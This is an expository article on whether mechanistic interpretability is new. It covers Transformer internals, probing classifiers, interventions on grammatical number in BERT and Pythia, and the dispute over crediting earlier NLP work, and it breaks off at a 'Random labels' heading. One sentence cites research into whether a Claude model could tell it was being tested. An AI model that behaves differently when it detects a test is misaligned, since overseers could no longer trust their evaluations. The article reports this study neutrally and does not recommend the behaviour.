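# Is mechanistic interpretability new? How it relates to earlier probing and analysis of language models

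## What there is to study inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how neural networks behave in terms of the computations inside them. Much of it now concerns language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, have been analysing the insides of such models since about 2016. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue that mechanistic interpretability researchers often reinvent the older NLP methods and rediscover their findings.

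### From a sentence to the next word

A language model computes the probability of each possible next word in a text. Most current models are Transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, follow the words "The man I saw yesterday" through a small Transformer called Pythia-70m, one of a family of open models built for research. The word "is" would be a grammatical continuation, while "are" would not. The model computes the probabilities of both words from the text by doing arithmetic on lists of numbers.

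The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of less common ones. Each of the five tokens here has a number in the model's vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. For example, "The" is 510 and "man" is 637. A table called the embedding matrix then supplies a vector, a list of 512 numbers, for each token. Each vector is the starting point of a residual stream, a running total for that token to which each of the model's six layers adds its results.

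Every layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token's stream to another's. A head computes three shorter vectors from each stream, called the query, the key and the value. To update the stream at "yesterday", the head compares the query from "yesterday" with the key from each of the five tokens by a dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add the results). A function called softmax turns the five dot products into positive shares that sum to one. The head then averages the five value vectors, weighted by those shares, and a further matrix converts the average into a vector that can be added to the stream at "yesterday". If the share for "man" is 0.9, most of the added information comes from "man", and researchers say that "yesterday" attends to "man". In this kind of model, a token can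 attend only to itself and to tokens on its left.

The feed-forward layer works on each stream separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of that list, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are what researchers usually mean by "neurons" in a Transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe a rough division of labour in which attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve facts. For one token, a layer of Pythia comes to this:

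new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + feed-forward output

After the sixth layer, the stream at "yesterday" determines the next word. The output matrix, or unembedding matrix, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final stream, and softmax converts the 50,304 scores into probabilities.

Every component adds to the stream, and the output matrix can be applied to each addition separately, so a score also splits into contributions from single components, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. If the attention heads together add 1.5 to the lead of "is" over "are", the feed-forward layers subtract 0.4, and the original vector for "yesterday" adds 0.2, the lead is 1.3, which makes "is" about 3.7 times as probable as "are".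 This sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that analysts commonly treat as a constant factor for a given input. The method counts only what a component contributes to the score directly, but a head in an early layer may matter mostly through what later layers compute from its output. To measure that indirect effect, a researcher has to change the head's output and run the rest of the model again.

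A language model involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text, and they change with every word. Pythia-70m has about 70 million weights. For the five tokens above, its residual streams at the start and after each layer hold 5 × 7 × 512 = 17,920 activations. The shares that a head gives to the different tokens are also activations, although the literature confusingly calls them attention weights.

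Three other models or designs recur in this research. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design before the Transformer, processes a sentence word by word and updates a vector, called its hidden state, at each word. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a Transformer that fills in masked words using the context on both sides. Its standard version has 12 layers and activation vectors of 768 numbers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a Transformer that, like Pythia, predicts the next token from the ones before it. A finding about BERT may not hold for GPT-2, because in BERT information can also move from later words to earlier ones.

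### Properties as directions

An activation vector has no labels on it. Researchers who look for grammar or meaning in one usually assume that a property corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and they call a property that a network represents a feature. Two dimensions are enough to show the idea. Suppose a model gave these activations to four nouns:

| Noun | Activation | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8) |
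|---|---|---|
| keys | (2.2, −0.4) | 1 |
| key | (1.0, −2.0) | −1 |
| dogs | (−1.0, 2.0) | 1 |
| dog | (−2.2, 0.4) | −1 |

Neither entry by itself separates plural from singular. The first is positive for both "keys" and "key", and the second is higher for "dog" than for "keys". The dot product with the direction (0.6, 0.8) does separate them. It is 1 for both plurals (for "keys", 2.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 1) and −1 for both singulars. The same two numbers independently encode whether the word names an object or an animal, since the dot product with the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 2 for "keys" and "key" and −2 for "dogs" and "dog".

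We can also use a direction to edit a vector precisely. Subtracting the number direction, (0.6, 0.8), once from the vector for "keys" gives (1.6, −1.2). The dot product of this vector with the number direction is zero, so the information about number is gone. Subtracting the direction twice gives (1.0, −2.0), which is the vector for "key". Neither edit affects the distinction between objects and animals.

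Researchers have found directions for many properties in real networks, but also representations that no single direction describes well. Barez and colleagues conclude that the assumption that networks represent properties as directions is a useful approximation in some settings and not a universal law. Even grammatical number, one of the best cases for the assumption, is less symmetrical than the table suggests. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for number directions in Pythia-70m with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, without labels. Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, but the corresponding singular features had less effect. They infer that the model marks plurals and treats the absence of a mark as singular. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev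 and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in the larger Pythia-1b, where certain neurons activate strongly on plural subjects but about as weakly on singular subjects as on words that aren't nouns.

### Present, used and passed on

An English verb agrees in number with its subject, so after "The keys to the cabinet" a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers can ask whether an activation contains the grammatical number of "keys", whether the model uses that information to choose the verb, and how the network computes it and passes it to the position where it predicts the verb. They can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next.

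Researchers usually test whether a property is present by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from activations. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a case in which grammatical number was present but didn't help with the task. They trained LSTMs on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, they kept only sentences with singular subjects, so that number could not help. They then probed the resulting sentence vectors for the number of the subject, using sentences with singular and plural subjects. For one type of LSTM, the probe was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 81.5% when the same network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

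The word vectors these networks started with are part of the explanation, because they came from earlier training on other text and already carried information about number. In a separate comparison, starting from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 71.8% to 67.5%, still well above chance. The control was also imperfect, because an automatic parser had sorted the sentences and its procedure matched the existing labels for subject number only 87.8% of the time. Some plural subjects probably slipped into the training data, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap as small as the one between 78.9% and 81.5%.

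Networks that need grammatical number for their task also contain information about it that they do not use. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m affect the verb. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues recovered number from BERT almost perfectly with a probe trained on nouns and verbs together. But when they erased the directions this probe had found from the activation at the masked verb, BERT's choice of verb hardly changed. Erasing directions found by a probe trained on masked verbs did change it. A model can only use information that its activations contain, but as Lasri and colleagues stress, it may not use everything they contain.

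Evidence of use comes from changing the activation and watching the output. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, did to BERT roughly what the example above did to "keys". They gave it sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" with the main verb masked, and used probes to find up to eight perpendicular directions, b₁ to b₈, that separate singular from plural subjects. If λ₁ to λ₈ are the components of an activation h along these directions, the edited activation is

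h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈)

With α = 1 the edit erases number, and with α = 2 it produces the mirror image. The effect was strongest with α = 5. BERT chose the right verb in 91.7% of cases before the edit, and the wrong one in 84.6% after every position was edited at layer 8.

Although the edit was large, it does not seem to have damaged the model generally. When Hao and Linzen applied it to words that are neither nouns nor verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before. Editing along eight random directions instead raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 53. So BERT uses these directions for grammatical number, at least on the uniform sentence patterns of the experiment.

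These results leave open how information about number gets from the subject to the verb. When Hao and Linzen edited only the subject's own activation at layer 8, accuracy never fell below 57.5%, which means that much of the information was already at other positions by then. Lasri and colleagues tested the route by blocking attention. Blocking attention from the masked verb to the subject over a range of layers lowered BERT's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, whereas stopping every token from attending to the subject lowered it by up to about 40. Most of the information therefore seems to reach the verb through other words in the sentence rather than directly from the subject.

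A full answer would name the steps. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest what they might be for "The man I saw yesterday", as a hypothesis to test. In their hypothesis, the vector for "man" has a component that represents "singular noun". In some attention head, the query at "yesterday" matches the key at "man", so the head copies this component to the position of "yesterday". As it is copied, a matrix converts it from "singular noun" to "singular verb". The output vectors of "is", "does" and "has" share the "singular verb" component, which raises their scores.

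More than one mechanism can produce the same behaviour, even within a single model. Yao and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-1b saved during training. The model handled 99.0% of their sentence pairs correctly after 2,000 of 143,000 steps, and 94.8% at the end. It used the subject's number throughout. Early in training, two heads in the last layer carried that information to the verb's position, but by step 18,000 a different head, two layers earlier, had become the most important one. Someone who knew only that the model used number could not have told that the mechanism had changed.

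Other models compute agreement differently. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traces agreement in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, mainly to one head, which adds a number direction to the residual stream at the last token, and to a small set of neurons in the final feed-forward layers that respond to that direction. The direction found with English sentences also flips the number of Spanish verbs. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes some heads that attend strongly from the verb's position to the subject and others that spread their attention over all the earlier words. The paper rightly calls this a partial account, because an attention pattern shows where a head takes information from but not what the information is.

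In the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues narrowed the main route down to 18 neurons and one attention head. A set of connected components like this is called a circuit. They do not claim that their circuit is the whole mechanism, because one of the two early heads and some neurons at the preposition still carry part of the signal.

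## Where the name came from, and the charge that it relabels old work

### A name coined for image models

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for research on image classifiers. He and other researchers, then at OpenAI, introduced it in the Circuits thread, a series of posts on Distill, an online machine learning publication. The series ran from March 2020 to April 2021, and its first post set out to explain neurons in terms of the weights that connect them.

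At the time, most interpretability research on images relied on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output. If S is the score that a classifier gives to "dog" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the simplest kind of map gives each pixel the value

saliency of pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

For example, if making a pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the pixel's saliency is about 3. The map shows which parts of a picture the score is sensitive to, but not what the network computes from them. The Circuits researchers wanted to understand the steps between the pixels and the score. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, gives the example of a curve detector, a neuron that responds to curves in an image. Its weights link it to later neurons that represent more complex features.

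Olah explained why he chose the name in social media posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit", because saliency maps had put the colleague off the whole subject. Olah wanted the name to show people with that opinion that he was doing something different, so that they would reconsider. By then, a series of papers had also questioned whether saliency maps were reliable.

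Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the approach was new and important in computer vision. But the contrast behind the name made much less sense in NLP, where researchers sometimes borrowed saliency methods but mainly studied the geometry of word vectors, attention patterns, probes and individual neurons. Some had even used the word "mechanism" for the algorithm inside a network, as Yonatan Belinkov did in his 2018 doctoral thesis. Few people in machine learning would have noticed, because images dominated the field. Saphra found that over three times as many papers in the 2020 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, referred to the main computer vision conference as to any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where NLP researchers publish.

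### Two communities, one kind of model

In 2021 the Circuits researchers who had moved to Anthropic, an AI company, turned from images to language. Their first report on Transformers compared the work to reverse engineering a computer program, in which a programmer tries to recover readable source code from machine code. A year later, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads. Given the text "A B A B A", these attention heads find an earlier "A" and, together with other heads, use the token after it to predict "B".

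NLP researchers had been publishing analyses of language models since 2016, at first mostly of LSTMs. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of them struggled to find an audience until the start of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing neural networks for language that quickly became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. In talk slides, Wiegreffe (2024) dates the first BlackboxNLP to November 2018 and the first conference track for interpretability and analysis to July 2020. That track, at ACL, opened about four months after the first Circuits post.

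The NLP researchers also had predecessors. Barez and colleagues trace the history back to Hinton, who showed in 1986 that neurons in a small network came to encode interpretable features of concepts. In 1991 Elman recorded the hidden states of a recurrent network as it read sentences word by word. He traced their path using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. A year later, Giles and colleagues extracted finite state automata from recurrent networks. This was already a form of reverse engineering, because an automaton is an explicit algorithm, a list of states with rules for moving between them.

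The two communities had little contact at first. Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at workshops by invitation only. Some opposed publishing it at all because they feared it would help people build more dangerous systems. Many had come from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they thought language models might threaten human existence and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed, and that its members may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as lack of interest.

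Popular guides for newcomers made the separation worse, because their reading lists on language models often started in 2021 or 2022. The ACL was also partly responsible, because its preprint policy discouraged people from submitting to its conferences, as Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge. It didn't change the policy until 2024.

### Four meanings, and a stricter fifth

By 2024 researchers were asking in public what made some interpretability work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term:

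- **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms, which means showing how intermediate representations turn inputs into outputs.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes the inside of a model, including its activations or weights.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research that comes from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models.

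They also report a stricter technical definition from researchers who work on causal analysis, including Atticus Geiger and Aaron Mueller. It requires a complete causal pathway from the model's input to its output. Few people have adopted it, and it would exclude most of the early work that made the field famous.

Three studies show how much depends on the choice. Ravichander and colleagues trained probes on LSTM activations but did not intervene on them, and found that the models encoded grammatical number even though their task did not require it. Hao and Linzen edited BERT's activations, which changed the verb it predicted. Olsson and colleagues described induction heads.

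| Meaning | Ravichander and colleagues (2020) | Hao and Linzen (2023) | Olsson and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No | Yes | Yes |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | No | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| End-to-end | No | No | No |

Under the cultural definitions, the answer depends on who did the work, and Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to a community by its lead authors' background and networks. The first two papers come from NLP circles. Belinkov, a co-author of the first, is a founder of BlackboxNLP, and Linzen co-wrote the report on its first meeting. By this criterion, Hao and Linzen's experiment falls outside mechanistic interpretability, although its method fits the narrow technical definition well.

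None of the three studies satisfies the end-to-end definition. Hao and Linzen showed that BERT uses certain directions to choose a verb, but not how it identifies the subject. An end-to-end explanation of induction heads would still have to show how the model recognises "A B A B A" as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to earlier tokens to predicting "B". A study that just compared a model's inputs with its outputs would count as mechanistic only in the broad cultural sense.

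People have drawn the line between mechanistic and other interpretability work inconsistently. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda, who now leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, counted activation patching as mechanistic. This technique replaces an activation from one input with the matching activation from another. Nanda attributed it to a 2022 paper on how GPT models store facts, although two papers had used it on neural networks in 2020. Yet he classed the 2022 paper, which uses the technique to find where to edit a model, as not mechanistic. The original contrast with saliency maps no longer holds either, because researchers in the field now use gradients to estimate which components matter. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, suggested in 2024 that the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network".

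### The charge

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers to language model interpretability brought a different culture, but that their goals and methods were "a direct continuation of the existing field". They match most of the newer techniques to older ones. Researchers in both communities have assigned roles to attention heads and single neurons. The older community trained probes to find properties in hidden states, and the newer one looks for interpretable directions in them with linear probes or sparse autoencoders. Steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, have a precedent in the arithmetic researchers did on word vectors after 2013. NLP researchers were also working on sparse representations by 2018.

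Arguments about method have also recurred. NLP researchers had already found that a property can be present in a representation without affecting behaviour, that a powerful probe can seem to find structure in random vectors, and that a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The newer community has had to deal with each of these problems as well. If its members did not know the earlier debates, they probably spent time on mistakes that others had already documented.

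Members of the NLP community had complained publicly since at least 2023. Andreas professed excitement that it was the season "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel, who had worked on removing information from representations, wrote that many of one post's claims had already appeared in earlier papers, and that the failure to acknowledge those papers was "not atypical". Yoav Artzi was reminded of an example in a 2014 paper and thought the ability under discussion was probably not new. Michael Saxon blamed researchers who did not engage seriously with the ACL literature, but also the ACL's preprint rules. Belinkov made the same complaint about a paper on controlling models through their representations. In 2024 Tim Davidson said it was both exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic community "rediscover" curved shapes in activation space.

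In a series of forum posts in 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper also criticised the field for ignoring related work. He works on AI safety himself, so his criticism is harder to attribute to rivalry between academic communities.

The charge combines two accusations that need different evidence. One is that mechanistic interpretability researchers failed to cite earlier work, and the other is that their results were not new. Whether a paper cites its predecessors doesn't determine whether its results are new. The complaints on social media are mostly about citation, and each concerns a particular paper or post, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was. Saphra and Wiegreffe go further by naming the older papers, which anyone can compare with the newer ones. But they are members of the NLP community writing about its rivals, and even if two methods are similar, the later one may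 have revealed more.

### The defence

The best-known attempt to say what is different about mechanistic interpretability is in Nanda's 2022 guide. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture, research taste and standards for what to believe, but he did not strictly define it. This is weak evidence of originality, since a group can have its own taste and still repeat what others have done. But taste affects which problems people choose and when they consider them solved, so a researcher who wants to recover an algorithm will keep working after a probe reaches 95% accuracy.

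A second defence is that detailed mechanisms explain more. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe this as the newcomers' reply to NLP researchers. For instance, a probe can show that number information is available in layer 8, while a circuit is supposed to show which components put it there and which ones read it. The reply is persuasive only where researchers have found such a mechanism and tested it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that most current research covers only fragments of the goal of reverse engineering a network. Some older work, such as the automata research of the early 1990s, also looked for detailed mechanisms.

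Saphra and Wiegreffe speak of direct continuity, but they don't claim that every finding was a repeat, and they give an example in the newcomers' favour. In 2019 Kovaleva and colleagues had described recurring patterns in the behaviour of BERT's individual attention heads. The work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that this discovery excited NLP researchers.

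The programme's ambition may also have been new. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes Olah as one of the first to make a truly systematic effort to open the black box and understand all its pieces. Amodei admits that his time at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has coloured his account, and he has an obvious interest in a history that centres on his own colleagues. The claim has some merit, because NLP researchers did tend to study one linguistic property at a time. But understanding every piece was still a goal, and the end-to-end definition shows how much of the work remained unfinished in 2024.

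Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the mechanistic interpretability community with making the whole subject popular. The community brought energy, students and money. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and student societies at elite universities discuss it over free meals. NLP researchers began to use the name for what they were already doing partly because students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and funders wanted to support it. Saphra and Wiegreffe openly discuss these incentives, which have nothing to do with whether the methods were new.

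### What the paper counts can tell us

Citation data could show whether mechanistic interpretability papers neglect the NLP literature. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this. It measured the influence of interpretability research within NLP, using all papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, plus the papers they cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in total. Interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that had existed since 2020. Most citations to these papers came from outside the subfield.

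Those figures show that the older community was still active when the newcomers arrived, but they do not measure how often either community cited the other. Mosbach and colleagues sorted papers by conference track, which does not separate mechanistic work from the rest. Their starting set also leaves out the places where most of the disputed work appeared: BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences, the forums and the blogs of companies such as Anthropic.

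A survey by Mosbach and colleagues offers a little evidence that the newer community has influenced the older one. Between March and June 2024, 138 people from the NLP community answered questions about interpretability research, and some named forum or company blog posts among the work that had influenced them. Mosbach and colleagues also mention Anthropic's 2021 description of components that read from and write to the "residual stream" as an example of the new metaphors that influential papers provide. However, the respondents volunteered, and 41.3% were doctoral students, so the survey may overrepresent people who follow newer trends.

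Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. They warn that such a search misses blog posts and papers that don't use the term. In other databases it also picks up unrelated research, such as medical papers that combine machine learning with models of disease. Mosbach and colleagues counted 160 papers at two conferences in 2023, though their category is much wider and includes studies of behaviour alone. Even so, 9 is clearly too low a count of that year's research on the inside of models.

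Use of the term has since grown quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability across three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before. Some of that growth must come from new research and some from researchers relabeling their work, but a count of papers can't show how much comes from each.

None of the studies cited here counts citations between the two literatures, so the accusation of neglect still rests on individual examples. Better data would be hard to collect. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on the mechanisms of intelligence, built a database of this literature and found the work scattered over preprints, conference papers and blogs, often with different terms for closely related mechanisms. It had to add blog posts that academic databases do not index. A researcher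 who searches only for current terms can easily miss an older paper on the same thing, which makes some of the missing citations easier to forgive but also makes accidental repetition more likely.

### The label in 2026

The term's meaning has widened across the field's own workshops. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML, in 2024, defined the field as reverse engineering the algorithms inside neural networks into mechanisms that humans can understand. For the 2026 edition, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as "the study of how neural networks function". The call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited work on every aspect of the subject, including tools, applications and theory. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that the previous workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, attracted over 600 people.

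The forum post *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?* explains to newcomers how the term's meaning changed. It quotes papers from November 2022 and January 2023 that defined the field as reverse engineering, and says that people now call this "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. The term without that qualifier now covers any use of weights or activations to understand, explain or predict behaviour. One commenter asked whether people really applied it to linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, and said that doing so would be "perverse". Another replied that people did, and linked to the posters from the ICML 2026 workshop.

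Part of the change came from inside the field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a move away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team adopted the broad definition of mechanistic interpretability, which is using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour, and advised researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and steering. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's research into whether its model Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested. Simple steering had worked better in that research than more complex methods.

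This change strengthens the charge in one respect. In 2022 a defender could say that mechanistic interpretability had an aim that probing did not. If a leading team now recommends probes as a first step and counts the result as mechanistic, that defence no longer applies to all work called mechanistic interpretability. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed their workshop to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches, so the older aim still has supporters.

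Narrower definitions are also still in use. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes the field as the search for algorithmic explanations of a network's internal workings. To decide what to include, the literature review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) used a list of methods that names circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders, transcoders (networks that learn a sparse substitute for part of a model) and steering vectors. The list omits probing, although Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, in a review published within about a year of that one, say that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic.

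Meanwhile, the older community has taken up both the new methods and the name. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Belinkov co-wrote, changed its title to use the new name. The 2024 preprint was titled as a history and survey of "causal interpretability", while the version in *Computational Linguistics*, an established journal of the older field, is titled as a survey of "mechanistic interpretability for NLP".

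Barez and colleagues describe how separate communities in NLP and computer vision studied related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, and came together under the new term as interest grew. They count Hinton, Elman and the researchers who extracted automata as part of the field's past, although those studies are decades older than its name. Saphra is a co-author, as are other researchers known for their work in NLP. The account is kinder than the one she and Wiegreffe gave in 2024, but does not contradict it. Barez and colleagues also concede that the newer work did not start from nothing, since they call the older work part of mechanistic interpretability's history.

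### Four ways to be new

The label is so wide that whether mechanistic interpretability is new depends on the definition. The field is about forty years old if the term covers all research on the inside of networks, but it has hardly begun under the end-to-end definition. It is more useful to compare an older and a newer study of the same kind on four points.

The first is the question. NLP researchers asked early on whether a model had learned a grammatical rule and where it stored the relevant information. How the weights compute the answer is a different question, though Olah was not the first to ask it. The second is the method. Two methods are the same if they perform the same operation on the network. "Activation patching" and "interchange intervention" are two terms for one operation, so switching terms does not make the method new.

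A finding can be new even when the question and the method are old. In 2016, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested whether LSTMs could learn grammatical dependencies, and in 2019, Lakretz and colleagues identified individual LSTM units that track number. Yao and colleagues also studied subject-verb agreement, and reported in 2026 that Pythia-1b shifts its agreement mechanism from one set of attention heads to another during training. Neither of the earlier titles mentions such a shift in a Transformer.

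The last point is the standard of evidence. A newer study may support an old conclusion better, for instance by intervening on a model where earlier work found only a correlation, or by adding a control baseline such as a random network or a simpler method. It may also fall short of a standard that the older community had already set. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that researchers now call for causal tests of the features that sparse autoencoders find, much as NLP researchers called for causal tests of probes several years before.

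## Probing classifiers, before and after the new name

Researchers in both communities train the same kinds of probe on the same kinds of activation, and they face the same difficulty. A probe is itself a trained model, so when it predicts a property correctly, its success may be partly due to what the probe learned in training rather than what the language model learned.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a model represents whether a noun is singular or plural. She runs several thousand sentences through the model and saves the layer's activation at each noun. She labels each activation "singular" or "plural", usually with the help of a corpus that linguists have annotated. Then she trains a classifier on, for example, 80% of the labelled activations and measures its accuracy on the other 20%. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

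A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability for each label:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row per label, and b is a vector with one number per label. Training adjusts only W and b, so that the correct labels become as probable as possible. With two labels the formula reduces to a single direction w and a single number b:

p(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The invented vector for "keys" in the first section was (2.2, −0.4). If training produces w = (1.8, 2.4) and b = 0, the dot product is 3 and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 95%. For "dog", whose vector is (−2.2, 0.4), the dot product is −3 and the probability of "plural" is 5%.

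A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one hidden layer of its own:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

Here g replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP can find properties that no single direction separates, but it can also memorise much more. With 45 labels and activations of 1,024 numbers each, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million.

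### What early probes found

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) traces the method to linear classifiers that Köhn and Gupta et al. trained on word vectors in 2015. In 2016, two NLP groups began probing the intermediate layers of networks, and Alain and Bengio independently did the same in computer vision. NLP researchers did most of the work that followed.

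Adi and colleagues (2017), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, probed sentence vectors by testing whether a classifier could recover from them a sentence's length, the words in it and their order. One kind of vector was the average of the sentence's word vectors, which is the same whatever order the words come in. The classifier could still tell which of two words came first much more often than by guessing. Some words usually precede others in English, and a classifier can learn that from its training examples without using the sentence vector.

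The best-known result concerns BERT's layers. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick gave their probes a weighted average of all the layers and let training choose the weights. If s₁ to s_L are the shares of the L layers, the average layer for a task is

1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + L·s_L

The averages put the tasks in roughly the order in which older NLP software performed them: parts of speech, then syntax, named entities, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. But an average can be misleading, because a task that relied half on layer 2 and half on layer 10 would average 6 even if layer 6 contributed nothing.

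Later NLP work qualified the result. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but finds it less tidy on closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) built a probe that also took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds. They found stronger regularities than those across layers, and doubted that depth was the best way to explain BERT.

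Most of this evidence came from BERT and its contemporaries. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) repeated the probing on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They trained probes for a word's lemma (the dictionary form, "walk" for "walked") and for its inflection, such as tense or number. In early layers, linear probes identified the English lemma 80 to 100% of the time. In later layers, their accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in one version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, but stayed fairly high in Pythia-6.9B. Linear probes recovered inflection with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 in nearly every layer, and MLP probes did no better.

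The pattern was the same in older and newer models, and in models with and without training to follow instructions, so the BERT literature is less likely to have described a quirk of one design. The pattern fits the idea of a pipeline only loosely, because probes could read inflection as easily in the last layers as in the first. Turkish was hardest for the probes, whose accuracy on lemmas fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

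### What an untrained network can do

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs trained on the same kind of text for different tasks: language modelling, translation, reconstructing the input sentence, and predicting the preceding or following sentence. They probed the hidden states for each word's part of speech (45 tags) and its "supertag", one of 1,327 finer categories that describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. As a baseline, they used an untrained LSTM with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1.

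When Zhang and Bowman gave the probe all of the roughly 50,000 labelled sentences, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. When they gave it only 1% of the sentences, the untrained network fell below every trained model, and also below a method that ignores the network and always picks a word's most frequent tag. The best trained model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags with the smaller set.

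They suspected that the probe was memorising. A random LSTM's hidden states still contain the words it reads in scrambled form, so a probe with enough training examples can identify nearby words and recall the tag that usually goes with them. To check this, they trained classifiers to name a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and these worked better on the untrained network than on any of the trained ones. Probes for tags needed far fewer examples on the trained models, so those models had learned something about grammar, but the accuracy of a probe trained on many examples is a very poor measure of how much.

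### Random labels

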